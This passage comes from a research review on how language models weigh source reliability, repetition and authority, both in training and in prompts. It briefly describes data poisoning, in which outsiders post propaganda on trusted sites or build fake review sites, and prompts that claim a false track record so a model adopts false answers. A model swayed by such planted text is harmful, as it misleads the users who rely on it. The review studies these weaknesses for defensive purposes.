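The tags in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues did influence learning, even though they were meaningless strings. This may be because other training text repeatedly contradicted the statements with the unreliable tag, so ignoring those statements improved the model's predictions. Nothing in the new text contradicted the labelled claims. A warning may do little during training unless the model has already been trained to learn less from text that carries one. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by adding training text that repeatedly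 contradicts claims with warning labels.

One kind of label that did work was an instruction to pretend that a false account was true, which Slocum and colleagues put at the start of training conversations. Once they removed the instruction, the model's answers no longer reflected the account. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role instead of changing its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents.

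*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes deliberately training models on falsehoods, each labelled as false and paired with a correction. The warning-label results suggest that most of any benefit would come from the corrections, because they change which claim the training text supports. A model can still learn a false statement that is only labelled as false.

### Widespread errors and correct minorities

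A widespread misconception is dangerous more because the people who are wrong all give the same answer than because there are many of them. The correct claim has to compete with all of them together, whereas it could still be the most common answer if their errors were scattered.

Coordinated propaganda is deliberately consistent, so it has the same advantage. Its documents may all come from one office, in which case they should count as one source, as the odds for copied posts showed, but training has no reliable way to detect this. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders could get text into pretraining data by posting it in public discussions on other people's websites. A trusted site's address would then appear above text the site didn't write, so a model that had learned to trust the site might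 give the propaganda more weight. They also stress the need to estimate how much of this text survives developers' filters.

Weighting sources by reliability can also hurt a correct minority. In the early 1980s, most medical texts blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was usually responsible. The texts were authoritative and reliable on most other subjects, so a model that weighted sources well would have favored their explanation even more strongly than one that only counted claims. Weighting helps a minority source when it has the better record, as the county register does, but not when the best sources share the mistake.

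A correct minority claim may still have an advantage if it helps to predict other text. Reports of patients whose ulcers healed after antibiotics fit the bacterial explanation better than the stress explanation, even if they don't mention the dispute. Krestnikov tried something similar by adding steps that checked the results of the mathematics problems in another way, so that the false rule led to contradictions. The smallest model then favoured the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%, and the largest in 60.5%, up from 51.4%. These results are only suggestive, because they come from the pairwise test and there is no aggregate share for this experiment.

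## Where in the network could a source's reliability be represented?

If training teaches a model to prefer the county register's 1934 to the blogs' 1931, the network must encode that preference somehow. The model might store a label with each fact that records its source, and use that label when it answers. It might instead have a stronger memory of the register's year and no record of where either year came from. Or it might make a fresh judgement of reliability only when the prompt names a source, by recognising a register as the kind of document that tends to be right.

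| | Stored label | Stronger memory | Fresh judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, when the question names no source | Finds the source | Finds at most how firmly the model holds the answer | Finds nothing about the source |
| Intervention on the network | Changing the label changes the answer | Only strengthening or weakening a claim itself changes the answer | Changing how the model represents the named source changes the answer |
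| Self-report | Can be accurate | Can only be a guess | Can be accurate, because the source is in the prompt |

A model could combine these, but the difference matters in practice. Suppose further training revealed that a clerk had invented half of the register. A model with stored labels could lower its confidence in every date it had learned from the register, while a model with only stronger memories could not identify which dates those were. The failed tag probes in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues are only modest evidence for a stronger memory over a stored label.

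### Reading information and showing that a model uses it

As a transformer processes a token, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which adds to their values. A successful probe shows that these numbers contain some piece of information, but not that the information affects the answer, because later layers may not use it.

To test for an effect, researchers have to change the activity. They often look for a direction, which they calculate by averaging the activity over prompts with some property, averaging it over prompts without the property, and subtracting. They can then add the direction to the activity, which is called steering, or remove it. If h is the activity and v is the direction, scaled to length one, removal gives

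h′ = h − (h · v)v.

A third method, activation patching, copies activity from one run of a model into another. If the answer changes as predicted, and an equally large change in a random direction has little effect, the direction being tested probably matters. Removing a direction usually gives better evidence than adding it, since a large enough addition may produce behaviour that the model's ordinary activity never would.

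### Two universities for one person

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied how a model holds two incompatible facts from its training. They wrote short Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of the people had two biographies that disagreed about a university or an employer, and the rest had one. They further trained four models, with one to four billion parameters, on this text. They also trained a clean version of each model, leaving out one biography from every conflicting pair.

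Decoding the activity at each layer as if it were the final one gives a rough view of the prediction as it forms, which helps show where the conflict appears. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, predictions for the two versions became more certain at the same pace until layer 40. After that, predictions for the clean version kept becoming more certain, while those for the other became less certain as competing answers gained probability. In the other three models, the conflict also appeared only in the last few layers.

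The researchers then tried to change the answers through the attention heads, the units within a layer that each apply the attention mechanism separately. For each person, they found the 30 heads that contributed most to the losing answer and amplified them fivefold. This flipped the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, so the losing fact was evidently still in the weights. The same method worked in only 48% to 78% of cases on real-world facts for which they had added a contradictory version to the training text.

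Pham and colleagues found little sign of a central place where the network resolves such conflicts. When they replaced the activity of heads that were important for at least half of the people with that of the clean model, between 5% and 52% of answers about invented people flipped, as did between 3% and 29% of answers about real-world facts. They think it more likely that separate groups of heads retrieve each fact and that the stronger signal determines the answer.

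A stronger memory would work this way. Reliability would only have to strengthen one signal during training, and the model would never need to compare sources when answering. But the conflicting biographies didn't come from sources of different reliability, so the model had no reason to store anything about where they came from. The interventions also covered only attention heads, although earlier work suggests that the layers between them help store facts. Repeating the experiment with a reliable tag on one biography and an unreliable tag on the other would show whether the two facts differ only in strength.

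### Can a label stay attached to a fact?

The best evidence that a model can keep any label from training comes from the earlier experiments on training order, in which a probe could tell whether a model learned about an alias early or late. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting the model's confidence, Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched early and late aliases on several measures of confidence. The probe remained accurate at most positions in the prompt. After 30 more training passes through all the groups mixed together, it still distinguished the first group from the last 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

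A source label would have to be more precise than this. The register and the blogs all cover the Ellery Bridge, so a label attached to the bridge could not distinguish between them, and each year would need its own label. The researchers came close to testing this in a version where every person appeared in both stages of training but with different questions. A probe could identify the stage in which a question had appeared only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased even that signal. The model seems to have encoded the training stage much better for names than for individual statements, which makes a separate source label for every claim less plausible.

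Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that the model uses the trace when it answers ordinary questions. The model could report when it had learned about an alias, but only after being trained to do so. A source label might likewise exist without affecting answers until later training taught the model to use it.

A model could also represent whether each claim is true, rather than whether its source is reliable. Several groups have found directions that separate true statements from false ones, and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reviews this work. One such direction worked across subjects and model families. However, a 2025 study found that probes for truth transferred between similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of fact, but failed on tasks of a different type. It concluded that models have several representations of truth rather than one.

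Even a truth direction that worked in every setting wouldn't show that a model had weighted its sources, because agreement or frequency could also produce one. The small models that learned to separate true and false statements in invented text did so using statements that tended to be true or false together, with no sources to rely on.

### Attention is a poor measure of trust

It is tempting to look for trust in the attention shares, since they determine how much each token draws on the ones before it. If a head gives earlier token i a share aᵢ, and that token offers the information vᵢ, the head passes on

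a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A token's effect therefore depends on both its share of the attention and the length of its vᵢ. A token with 80% of the attention but a vᵢ of length 0.01 contributes 0.008. A newspaper's name with 5% of the attention and a vᵢ of length 2 contributes 0.1, over twelve times as much.

Something similar happens with web addresses. Fan and colleagues measured their model's attention on 100 web pages, each with its address at the top. Much of the attention on the address went to "https://", which is almost the same everywhere and reveals nothing about the page. This was the only part of the address that brought no benefit on its own. The site name and the rest of the address did help, but they received much less attention.

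A head's attention shares must add up to one, so even when no token is relevant, the attention must go somewhere, often to the first few tokens. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

More attention can even go with lower quality. In the version of the experiment that put five meaningless symbols before every document, the fourth symbol received noticeably more attention from low- and medium-quality documents than from high-quality ones. Attention carried information about quality, but no one could have predicted whether higher quality would mean more attention or less. A model that has learned to discount a hoax site also has to attend to the site's name to do so.

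### Memory against the prompt

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested how models respond when a prompt contradicts a memorised fact. Each prompt stated a false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the country's capital. Pairing 248 countries with other countries' capitals gave almost 63,000 prompts. Models were more likely to give the memorised answer when the country's name was common in the training data. They were also less likely to accept a false capital whose name was common, so they accepted Beijing less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, relied more on memory.

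In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the researchers found one attention head, out of 384, that strongly promoted the memorised answer. When they multiplied its contribution by −0.7, the model gave the false capital from the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one only 4% of the time. Making the model give the memorised answer was harder. The head promoted geographical information in particular, and the method didn't always work on other kinds of fact, so the head probably helps the model recall places rather than controlling whether it uses memory or the prompt in general.

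Du and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed separate measures of how persuasive a text is and how easily a model changes its answer about a particular person or place. They also found that models' answers were harder to change about things that had probably appeared more often in training. In both studies, frequency explains part of the competition, but neither shows that the network represents the reliability of whoever made the claim.

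A 2025 study, cited in *Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026), questions the division into memory heads and prompt heads, arguing that the same heads can carry both kinds of information. Assefa and Cho themselves studied conflicts between two documents in the prompt. In a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, they found a direction that almost perfectly separated answers based on one document from answers based on the other. Swapping the order of the documents didn't change this, so the direction wasn't just tracking position.

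Steering along the direction also changed the answers. The model normally used the second document 51.5% of the time. Steering one way raised this to 74.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%, while steering along a random direction left it almost unchanged. The effect was much weaker in a Gemma model with a billion parameters, where steering changed which source the model used in 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

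This direction represents which document the model is following, but not why. It was clearest while the model was writing its answer and much weaker at the end of the prompt, so it may arise after whatever determined the choice. Assefa and Cho also found that a different direction, in a later layer, tracked whether the Qwen model would mention the disagreement. Even when told to describe any conflict, the model did so in only 35.3% of replies. A network can therefore represent its choice of source without that information appearing in the reply.

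### What changes when the prompt names a source

A fresh judgement still depends on knowledge stored in the weights, because a model can't recognise the BBC as reliable unless it has learned something about the BBC. That knowledge would be about the source, so the model wouldn't need to label every fact. *Brand-as-Memory* provides evidence of such stored reputations in models that read images as well as text. The researchers showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same news articles under the mastheads of eight outlets and measured how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether this was a credible news source.

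Probes could separate the four high-credibility outlets from the four low-credibility ones at every layer, even the first. But some of their success must have come from recognising the outlets' names, because in a control test probes could also learn arbitrary labels for the same outlets better than chance.

Activation patching was more informative. The researchers copied activity from a run with the *Daily Mail* masthead into a run with the *National Enquirer* masthead, which the model rated much lower. Patching had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers. It began to have an effect at layer 19, and by layer 21 it was enough to change the answer from "No" to "Yes". The researchers conclude that the model forms its judgement in these layers. But they patched only the last token of the prompt, so the judgement might have formed earlier, at the masthead, and reached the last token only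 in these layers.

Steering along a credibility direction also shifted the model's ratings of seven outlets that the researchers hadn't used to find the direction, though less than it shifted ratings of the original eight. This is fairly good evidence that the model stores outlets' reputations in a common form and uses them when rating sources. But the researchers asked the model about the source, so the experiment doesn't show that the same direction determines which claims the model believes.

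In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note to trivia questions that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". For comparison, other prompts attributed the same wrong answer to a user who claimed to be an expert. In three families of models, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the false source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11 points. This suggests that the models' responses to a source and to a user were at least partly separate.

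Finding a direction that tracks endorsements doesn't show that the model relies on it. In Gemma-4, such a direction reliably indicated whether the prompt contained an endorsement, and the model often followed false endorsements. But removing the direction reduced agreement with the false source only from 58.7% to 55.8%, so something else in the network must have produced most of the endorsements' effect.

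In the other models, the direction does affect answers, but it represents a claim to authority rather than reliability, since the "verified source" had no history of being right. Much of the direction may not concern sources, because the source and user directions were almost parallel (cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical). Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly represent that someone has endorsed an answer. They didn't test whether a model still benefits from correct sources after the direction is removed.

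### Careful language and impossible numbers

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) separates authority from reliability more clearly. In its prompts, four sources in a workplace message thread give conflicting estimates. One of them, an analyst, describes a method and reports statistics, some of which are impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400.

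The researchers trained probes on one subject, such as marketing, and tested them on another, such as public health. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes trained to distinguish appropriate methods from irrelevant technical jargon scored 0.83 in a Qwen model and 0.92 in an OLMo model. Probes trained to detect whether the numbers were possible scored only 0.52 and 0.56.

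The models could represent the problem with the numbers when the prompt contained only the analyst's message. In that setting, the probes for impossible numbers scored 0.87 and 0.88. These averages are somewhat inflated, because probes that were consistently wrong on a new subject were scored as if their answers had been reversed. Still, the information was much easier to find than when the model had to weigh four sources.

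Pradhan and Goley then tested whether the Qwen model used the analyst's description. They disrupted the model's activity on those words, then restored it one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate returned. The description had a large effect when the analyst disagreed with everyone else and almost none when most of the others agreed. The results were nearly the same for valid and impossible statistics. The model was using the description as a sign of careful work, but it was not using any comparable sign that the work was wrong.

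### An answer without its evidence

Weighing sources well also involves knowing how firmly to hold the resulting answer. One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but the next toss should matter much more in the first case. If every bias of the coin was equally likely beforehand, the chance of heads after k heads in n tosses is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

One more head raises the estimate to 60% after the two tosses, but only to 51% after the forty.

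*Same Answer, Different Future* uses such examples to measure how many new tosses a model's estimate is worth. An estimate based on 64 tosses should be worth 64, but across nine models it was worth 20 to 53 when the prompt listed the tosses and 9 to 151 when the prompt gave only the totals. In tests where a model first wrote down the counts, the figure was 58 to 67 in both cases. The researchers conclude that models hold an answer without the evidence behind it and work out how firm it should be by rereading the text.

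Steering gave a similar result. In two models with eight billion parameters, it could produce the same estimate as a long list of tosses. Sixteen new tosses then removed the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length did not.

The experiment covers only evidence in the prompt, and a model can't reread the text from which it learned a fact in training. If the same is true of stored facts, a model could answer 1934 with the confidence the register deserves, then abandon that answer after reading one travel blog.

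## When documents in the prompt disagree, does authority or repetition win?

A chatbot that searches the web may read both the county register and several travel blogs, with each publisher's name next to its date, so it doesn't need to remember who said what. But a search for the Ellery Bridge would return many more blogs than registers, and repetition could mislead the chatbot here too.

Researchers studied such conflicts before they tested the effect of the publisher's name. In 2024, Xie and colleagues and Jin and colleagues showed that models tend to follow the majority of the documents. The same year, Wan, Wallace and Klein, in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, examined the relevance and style of documents, but not who wrote them. Schuster and colleagues added named sources. They also separated the effect of more sources from the effect of more copies of the same claim,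 which a majority usually combines.

### Sarah Kim's two birthdays

One of the fictional people in their study is Sarah Kim, a small business owner. The Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives her date of birth as 14 August 1987, and the social media user @AthleticRecess3286 gives it as 15 October 1986. Every other row in the two tables, from her height to her eye colour, is the same. The model has to answer A or B.

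Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the registry's table comes first and neither table names a source. The model gives A, the registry's date, a probability of 36% and B 54%, and the other 10% goes to tokens that aren't answers. The researchers ignore those tokens, so the registry's date gets 0.36/0.90, or 40%. Adding the names of the two sources raises this to 52%, a shift of 12 points. With the tables in the opposite order, adding the names raises it from 60% to 68%, a shift of 8 points. The source preference for this pair is the average of the two shifts, 10 points in the registry's favour.

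The model in this example tends to choose whichever table comes second, and subtracting the unsourced answer removes this position bias from the score. Many of the real models also had a strong position bias. Those with the strongest bias tended to show weaker source preferences, so the study may underestimate how much sources matter.

The researchers invented newspaper names by adding fictional places to common patterns from real American titles, such as "The … Herald". They made the usernames from random words and digits. In a separate check, every model correctly identified the type of source from its name at least 98% of the time.

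### Government first, then newspapers

The thirteen models are open, date from 2024 and early 2025, and have 3 to 72 billion parameters. All favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had a source, the overall order was government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the thirteen models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. This order stayed the same across several rewordings of the prompt, although the preference for a sourced table was weaker when the instructions didn't mention sources.

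All thirteen models also favoured the more popular of two similar sources. They preferred newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 to those with at most 5,000, and users with at least 1,000 followers to those with fewer than 100. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation as an article ID, so large numbers alone didn't cause it. The preference has some justification, because a bigger newspaper may well employ more fact-checkers, but it would also tend to make a model believe a popular site that is often wrong.

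Academic titles, age and sex had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured women, whereas research that Schuster and colleagues cite found that people give men more credibility. This counts slightly against their view that models absorb human credibility preferences from the training data, though post-training meant to reduce bias could explain the difference.

Nothing in the prompt settles which birthday is right, so a cautious model might decline to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models gave it a low probability. OLMo-2 7B gave it 0.2%, but Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% without sources and 46% with them. Eleven models kept the same order of preference among sources as before.

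### Two users, or one user twice

Schuster and colleagues then strengthened the social media side against a government agency in three ways. The table shows how far each one moved the models on average, compared with a baseline of one user against one agency.

| Condition | Copies of the users' table | Users named | Average shift | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-table majority | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points | Users |
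| One-table majority | 1 | 2 | 6.2 points | Agency |
| Repetition | 2 | 1 | 30.0 points | User |

A copy adds no evidence, so repetition should have had no effect, and the two majorities should have moved the models about equally. Instead, a second copy of the table moved them by about 30 points, while a second name moved them by only 4 to 6.

The extra name may have had little effect because the models overlooked it, since it takes up only a few tokens in a header, while a second table adds twelve rows. That wouldn't explain why the extra copy had such a large effect.

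One possible reason is that models are trained to predict the next token. Text that has already appeared twice in a document is fairly likely to appear again, so copying it helps with prediction, even though it's a bad way to judge evidence. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

Repetition moved the models most when neither side had a source, so naming a source had some influence. But most models still favoured a repeated table with no source over a single table from a named source.

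The models also had to answer without reasoning first. A model that could first write "both of these tables come from the same user" might do better. The repeated table was an exact copy, which a search tool could delete more easily than a reworded one.

### Instructions and retraining

The researchers next told the models to identify the sources, judge their credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, and it rightly reduced the effect of one user's repeated table more than the effect of two different users. But only the largest Llama model consistently returned to its original ranking of sources.

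Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues used two copies of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, and left the first unchanged. They trained the second so that its answers to prompts with a repeated table would match the first one's answers to the same prompts without the repetition. If f is the original model, g is the copy in training, U is a prompt without repetition and R is the same prompt with it, the quantity to minimise is

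0.2 × D(f(U), g(U)) + 0.8 × D(f(U), g(R)),

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the original preferences in place, and the second removes the effect of repetition.

The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, and the test used only government agencies and social media users. Before training, the model favoured the agency over the user by 3.4 points. Repeating the user's table shifted it 33.2 points towards the user, so it then favoured the user by roughly 30 points. After training, and with an instruction to consider credibility, the model favoured the agency by 9.1 points and repetition shifted it only 7.2 points towards the user, so it should still slightly favour the agency.

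In the comparison between an agency and an unsourced table, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency.

The researchers trained the model specifically to resist repetition, so this result isn't evidence that prediction teaches the skill. But the original failure probably wasn't due to a lack of capacity, since a model with only four billion parameters learned from 1,500 examples to discount most of the repetition.

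The models' stated preferences between sources also did not always match their choices. Schuster and colleagues asked thirteen models which of two sources was more credible, for fifteen kinds of comparison. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour and was stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction.

### Repetition also persuades people

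Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Hasher and colleagues (1977) had college students rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in later sessions, and the students rated these as more valid than the new ones, whether they were true or false. According to *CogBias* (2026), a later meta-analysis put the effect at about half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider medium-sized.

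The usual explanation, called fluency, is that familiar statements are easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Schuster and colleagues compare their repetition result to this effect, and cite a 1992 study by Begg and colleagues as evidence that repetition can outweigh a source's credibility for people too.

The outcome is similar in people and the model, but the cause is probably different. A person may find a claim familiar because they have forgotten that it came from someone unreliable. In the birthday test, the model doesn't have to remember the source, because the username appears directly above each copy of the table.

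Not all models rate repeated statements as truer. Bouleimen and colleagues had four models act as social media users and scroll through five short news feeds, each containing the same statement among other posts. The models then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. In some runs they rated how true the statements were, and in others how important, interesting or positive they were. If repetition raises every rating, the model may just be responding to familiarity.

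Gemma-3-4B rated repeated statements as truer, without a matching change in its other ratings. Qwen2.5-7B gave them higher ratings on every scale. Llama-3.1-8B gave slightly higher truth ratings but lower ratings on other scales, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change. In the three models whose truth ratings rose, the increase was largest for statements they had rated as less true when new. This may be partly because statements already rated near 7 have little room to rise.

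None of the feeds was built around a conflict between sources, so this experiment is a milder test than the birthday test. But Gemma, Qwen and Llama models all followed the repeated table in the birthday test, while related models responded in three different ways in this experiment. A general "illusory truth effect in language models" is therefore too simple a description.

### Do newer models do better?

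Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested thirteen mostly newer models, including GPT-6 Sol. In their scenarios, two observers disagree about a fact such as an object's location, and the prompt describes how often each observer's earlier reports were correct. The researchers swap the two records and count how many more choices go to the observer who now has the better one. They also vary whether supporting reports rest on separate observations or the same one. The table gives the change in the models' choices, in percentage points.

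| Model | Exchanging the records | Independence of the reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 0.4 |

When asked directly, all six models could nearly always identify the observer with the better record, so their differences came from how they used it. GPT-6 Sol followed the better record every time. If nothing else separates two observers, that is the right policy even when one record is only slightly better, because a forced choice can't express degrees of confidence. This policy may also explain why independence had so little effect on the model's choices, if the record had already settled most of them.

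GPT-5.4 did almost the opposite, making little use of the records but responding strongly to whether reports were independent. The older models had missed this distinction when comparing reports from two users with two reports from the same user. However, the scenarios state where each report came from, which makes copies much easier to spot than they usually are on the web.

Instructions also had a larger effect here. Zhang and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models an organised record of the evidence, then added an explicit principle for weighing it. The principle increased the effect of swapping the observers' records by 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other.

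Responding strongly to sources can lead models to adopt false answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), prompts attributed false answers to various sources and stated how often each had been right before. Models adopted the false answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher. They were particularly likely to follow what looked like the official output of a lookup tool. Trusting a source with a good record is sensible on average, but anyone who writes a prompt can claim such a record for any source.

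*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing the same question twice, once with a verified update and once with a plausible false one. If a model changes its answer both times, it has only become easier to persuade.

A majority doesn't always win either. In the workplace threads that Pradhan and Goley built, an analyst sometimes disagrees with all the other sources. They measure how far the model moves towards the analyst with

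(model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others).

A score of 0 means the model adopted the others' figure, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's. When the analyst only asserted a number, the score was close to 0. When the analyst described a sound method and gave plausible statistics, the score rose to 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.58 for GPT-5.4. If the others say 82% and the analyst says 49%, a score of 0.68 means the model estimated about 60%.

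So one source that appears careful can outweigh several that don't. Unfortunately, appearing careful was nearly enough by itself, since the scores were still 0.67 and 0.48 when the statistics were impossible.

Pradhan and Goley also told the models to check whether each source's numbers were consistent, and concluded that such instructions produce only blanket scepticism. Their conclusion fits Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score fell by about the same amount for valid and impossible statistics. It seems too strong for Opus 4.5, whose score fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones.

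### Propaganda and fake photographs

These experiments all use short, artificial prompts. Two tests from August 2026 looked at how commercial chatbots handle false claims that were actually circulating.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

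The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that 12 of 180 chatbot answers (7%) failed outright, compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results (15%). Most of the chatbot answers that neither debunked the story nor failed outright mixed accurate and misleading statements. The comparison with search engines is rough because a page of results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, whereas a chatbot had to write its own answer.

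Some of the answers did discuss sources. Asked about a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media. But Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine.

The results from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, look much worse. From February 2026, its reporters asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok about the claims they were checking, just before publishing each fact check and again afterwards. In five months they found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. For example, several models described an AI-generated picture of a damaged aeroplane window as a real photograph.

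Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so its 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate or compared with NPR's figures. Most of the errors concern pictures and videos. Errors like mistaking a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv are often failures to identify the footage, and may not involve a choice between sources. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT.

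In the second round of questions, after Full Fact published its article, all the models that had been wrong about the aeroplane window answered correctly. On other claims, Grok and one Gemini model corrected themselves, citing Full Fact's work. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. A single authoritative page can therefore be enough to change an answer, but it isn't always.

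A later Full Fact benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, tested leading chatbots repeatedly on the same 22 questions. None repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. Their mistakes were more ordinary, such as presenting outdated figures as current or applying one UK nation's rules to all four.

### Why chatbot tests can't isolate pretraining

A chatbot that rejects a Russian hoax may have learned in pretraining which outlets to distrust, but it could give the same answer for other reasons. The hoaxes in the NPR test were at most about seven months old, so the models had probably seen little or nothing about them in pretraining. Their information about each story came mainly from their search tools. If a search tool ranks a news agency's report first, it favours an authoritative source before the model reads the results.

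Authority and repetition also tend to favour the same claims on the web. Once several news organisations have debunked a hoax, a model that gives news organisations more weight and a model that only counts pages will both reject it. Abu-Fadel describes separate research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the others. Giving more weight to authoritative sources could produce that gap, but so could the presence of another page stating the truth.

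Post-training is another possible cause. When NPR asked OpenAI about the results, the company pointed to its Model Spec, which tells the assistant to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources".

Results can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported NewsGuard's finding that chatbots were spreading false information twice as often as a year earlier. During that year, developers had given the chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Companies sometimes change individual answers too. The Bing searches that failed in NPR's test stopped producing an AI summary after NPR shared them with Microsoft.

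The birthday test gives every model the same two tables instead of using the search tool, but the models had been through post-training. Running the test on the same models before post-training would show how much of the preference for government agencies was already there. This is possible for OLMo-2, one of the four families in the study, because its developers publish both versions.

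## Do models act on the reliability judgements they can state?

A chatbot that searches the web mostly finds real outlets, and models will usually rate their credibility if asked. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to score each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if they knew nothing about it. The latest version of the study covers nine models from 2024: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two Gemini models.

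The researchers compared ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another, but only 0.50 with human experts' ratings.

Some ratings were based on mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Within each model family, smaller models tended to make more mistakes, while larger ones more often declined to rate a site.

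In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about a third of these unreliable.

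### Judgement or repeated reputation?

These ratings might show that models can judge an outlet, or only that they can repeat what others have written about it. Loru and colleagues tested this by giving the models each outlet's web address without its homepage. Gemini's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models therefore kept most of their performance without reading any of the outlet's content.

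Loru and colleagues conclude that models probably rely on associations from training rather than evaluate the content. They call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Yang and Menczer similarly suspect that models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data. This would also explain why models from different companies agree so well, since their training data probably overlaps.

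Relying on reputation can be reasonable. Few readers of a Reuters report check the agency's record first. But it matters how the model learned the reputation. It could have inferred it from the agency's record, if other documents in the training data tended to agree with Reuters reports. Or it could have read many pages that call Reuters reliable, and learned this the same way it learned that Paris is the capital of France. In that case, its judgement might depend more on how often those pages made the claim than on whether the claim was true.

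Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings online, so some models may have been trained on the ratings that researchers compare their answers with. Yang and Menczer warn that bad actors could exploit this by creating fake review sites. A useful test would be to have a model rate an outlet that nobody has reviewed but whose reports other documents often contradict. If the model gave it a low rating from the web address alone, it would have to have learned from the outlet's record.

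### One claim, different outlets

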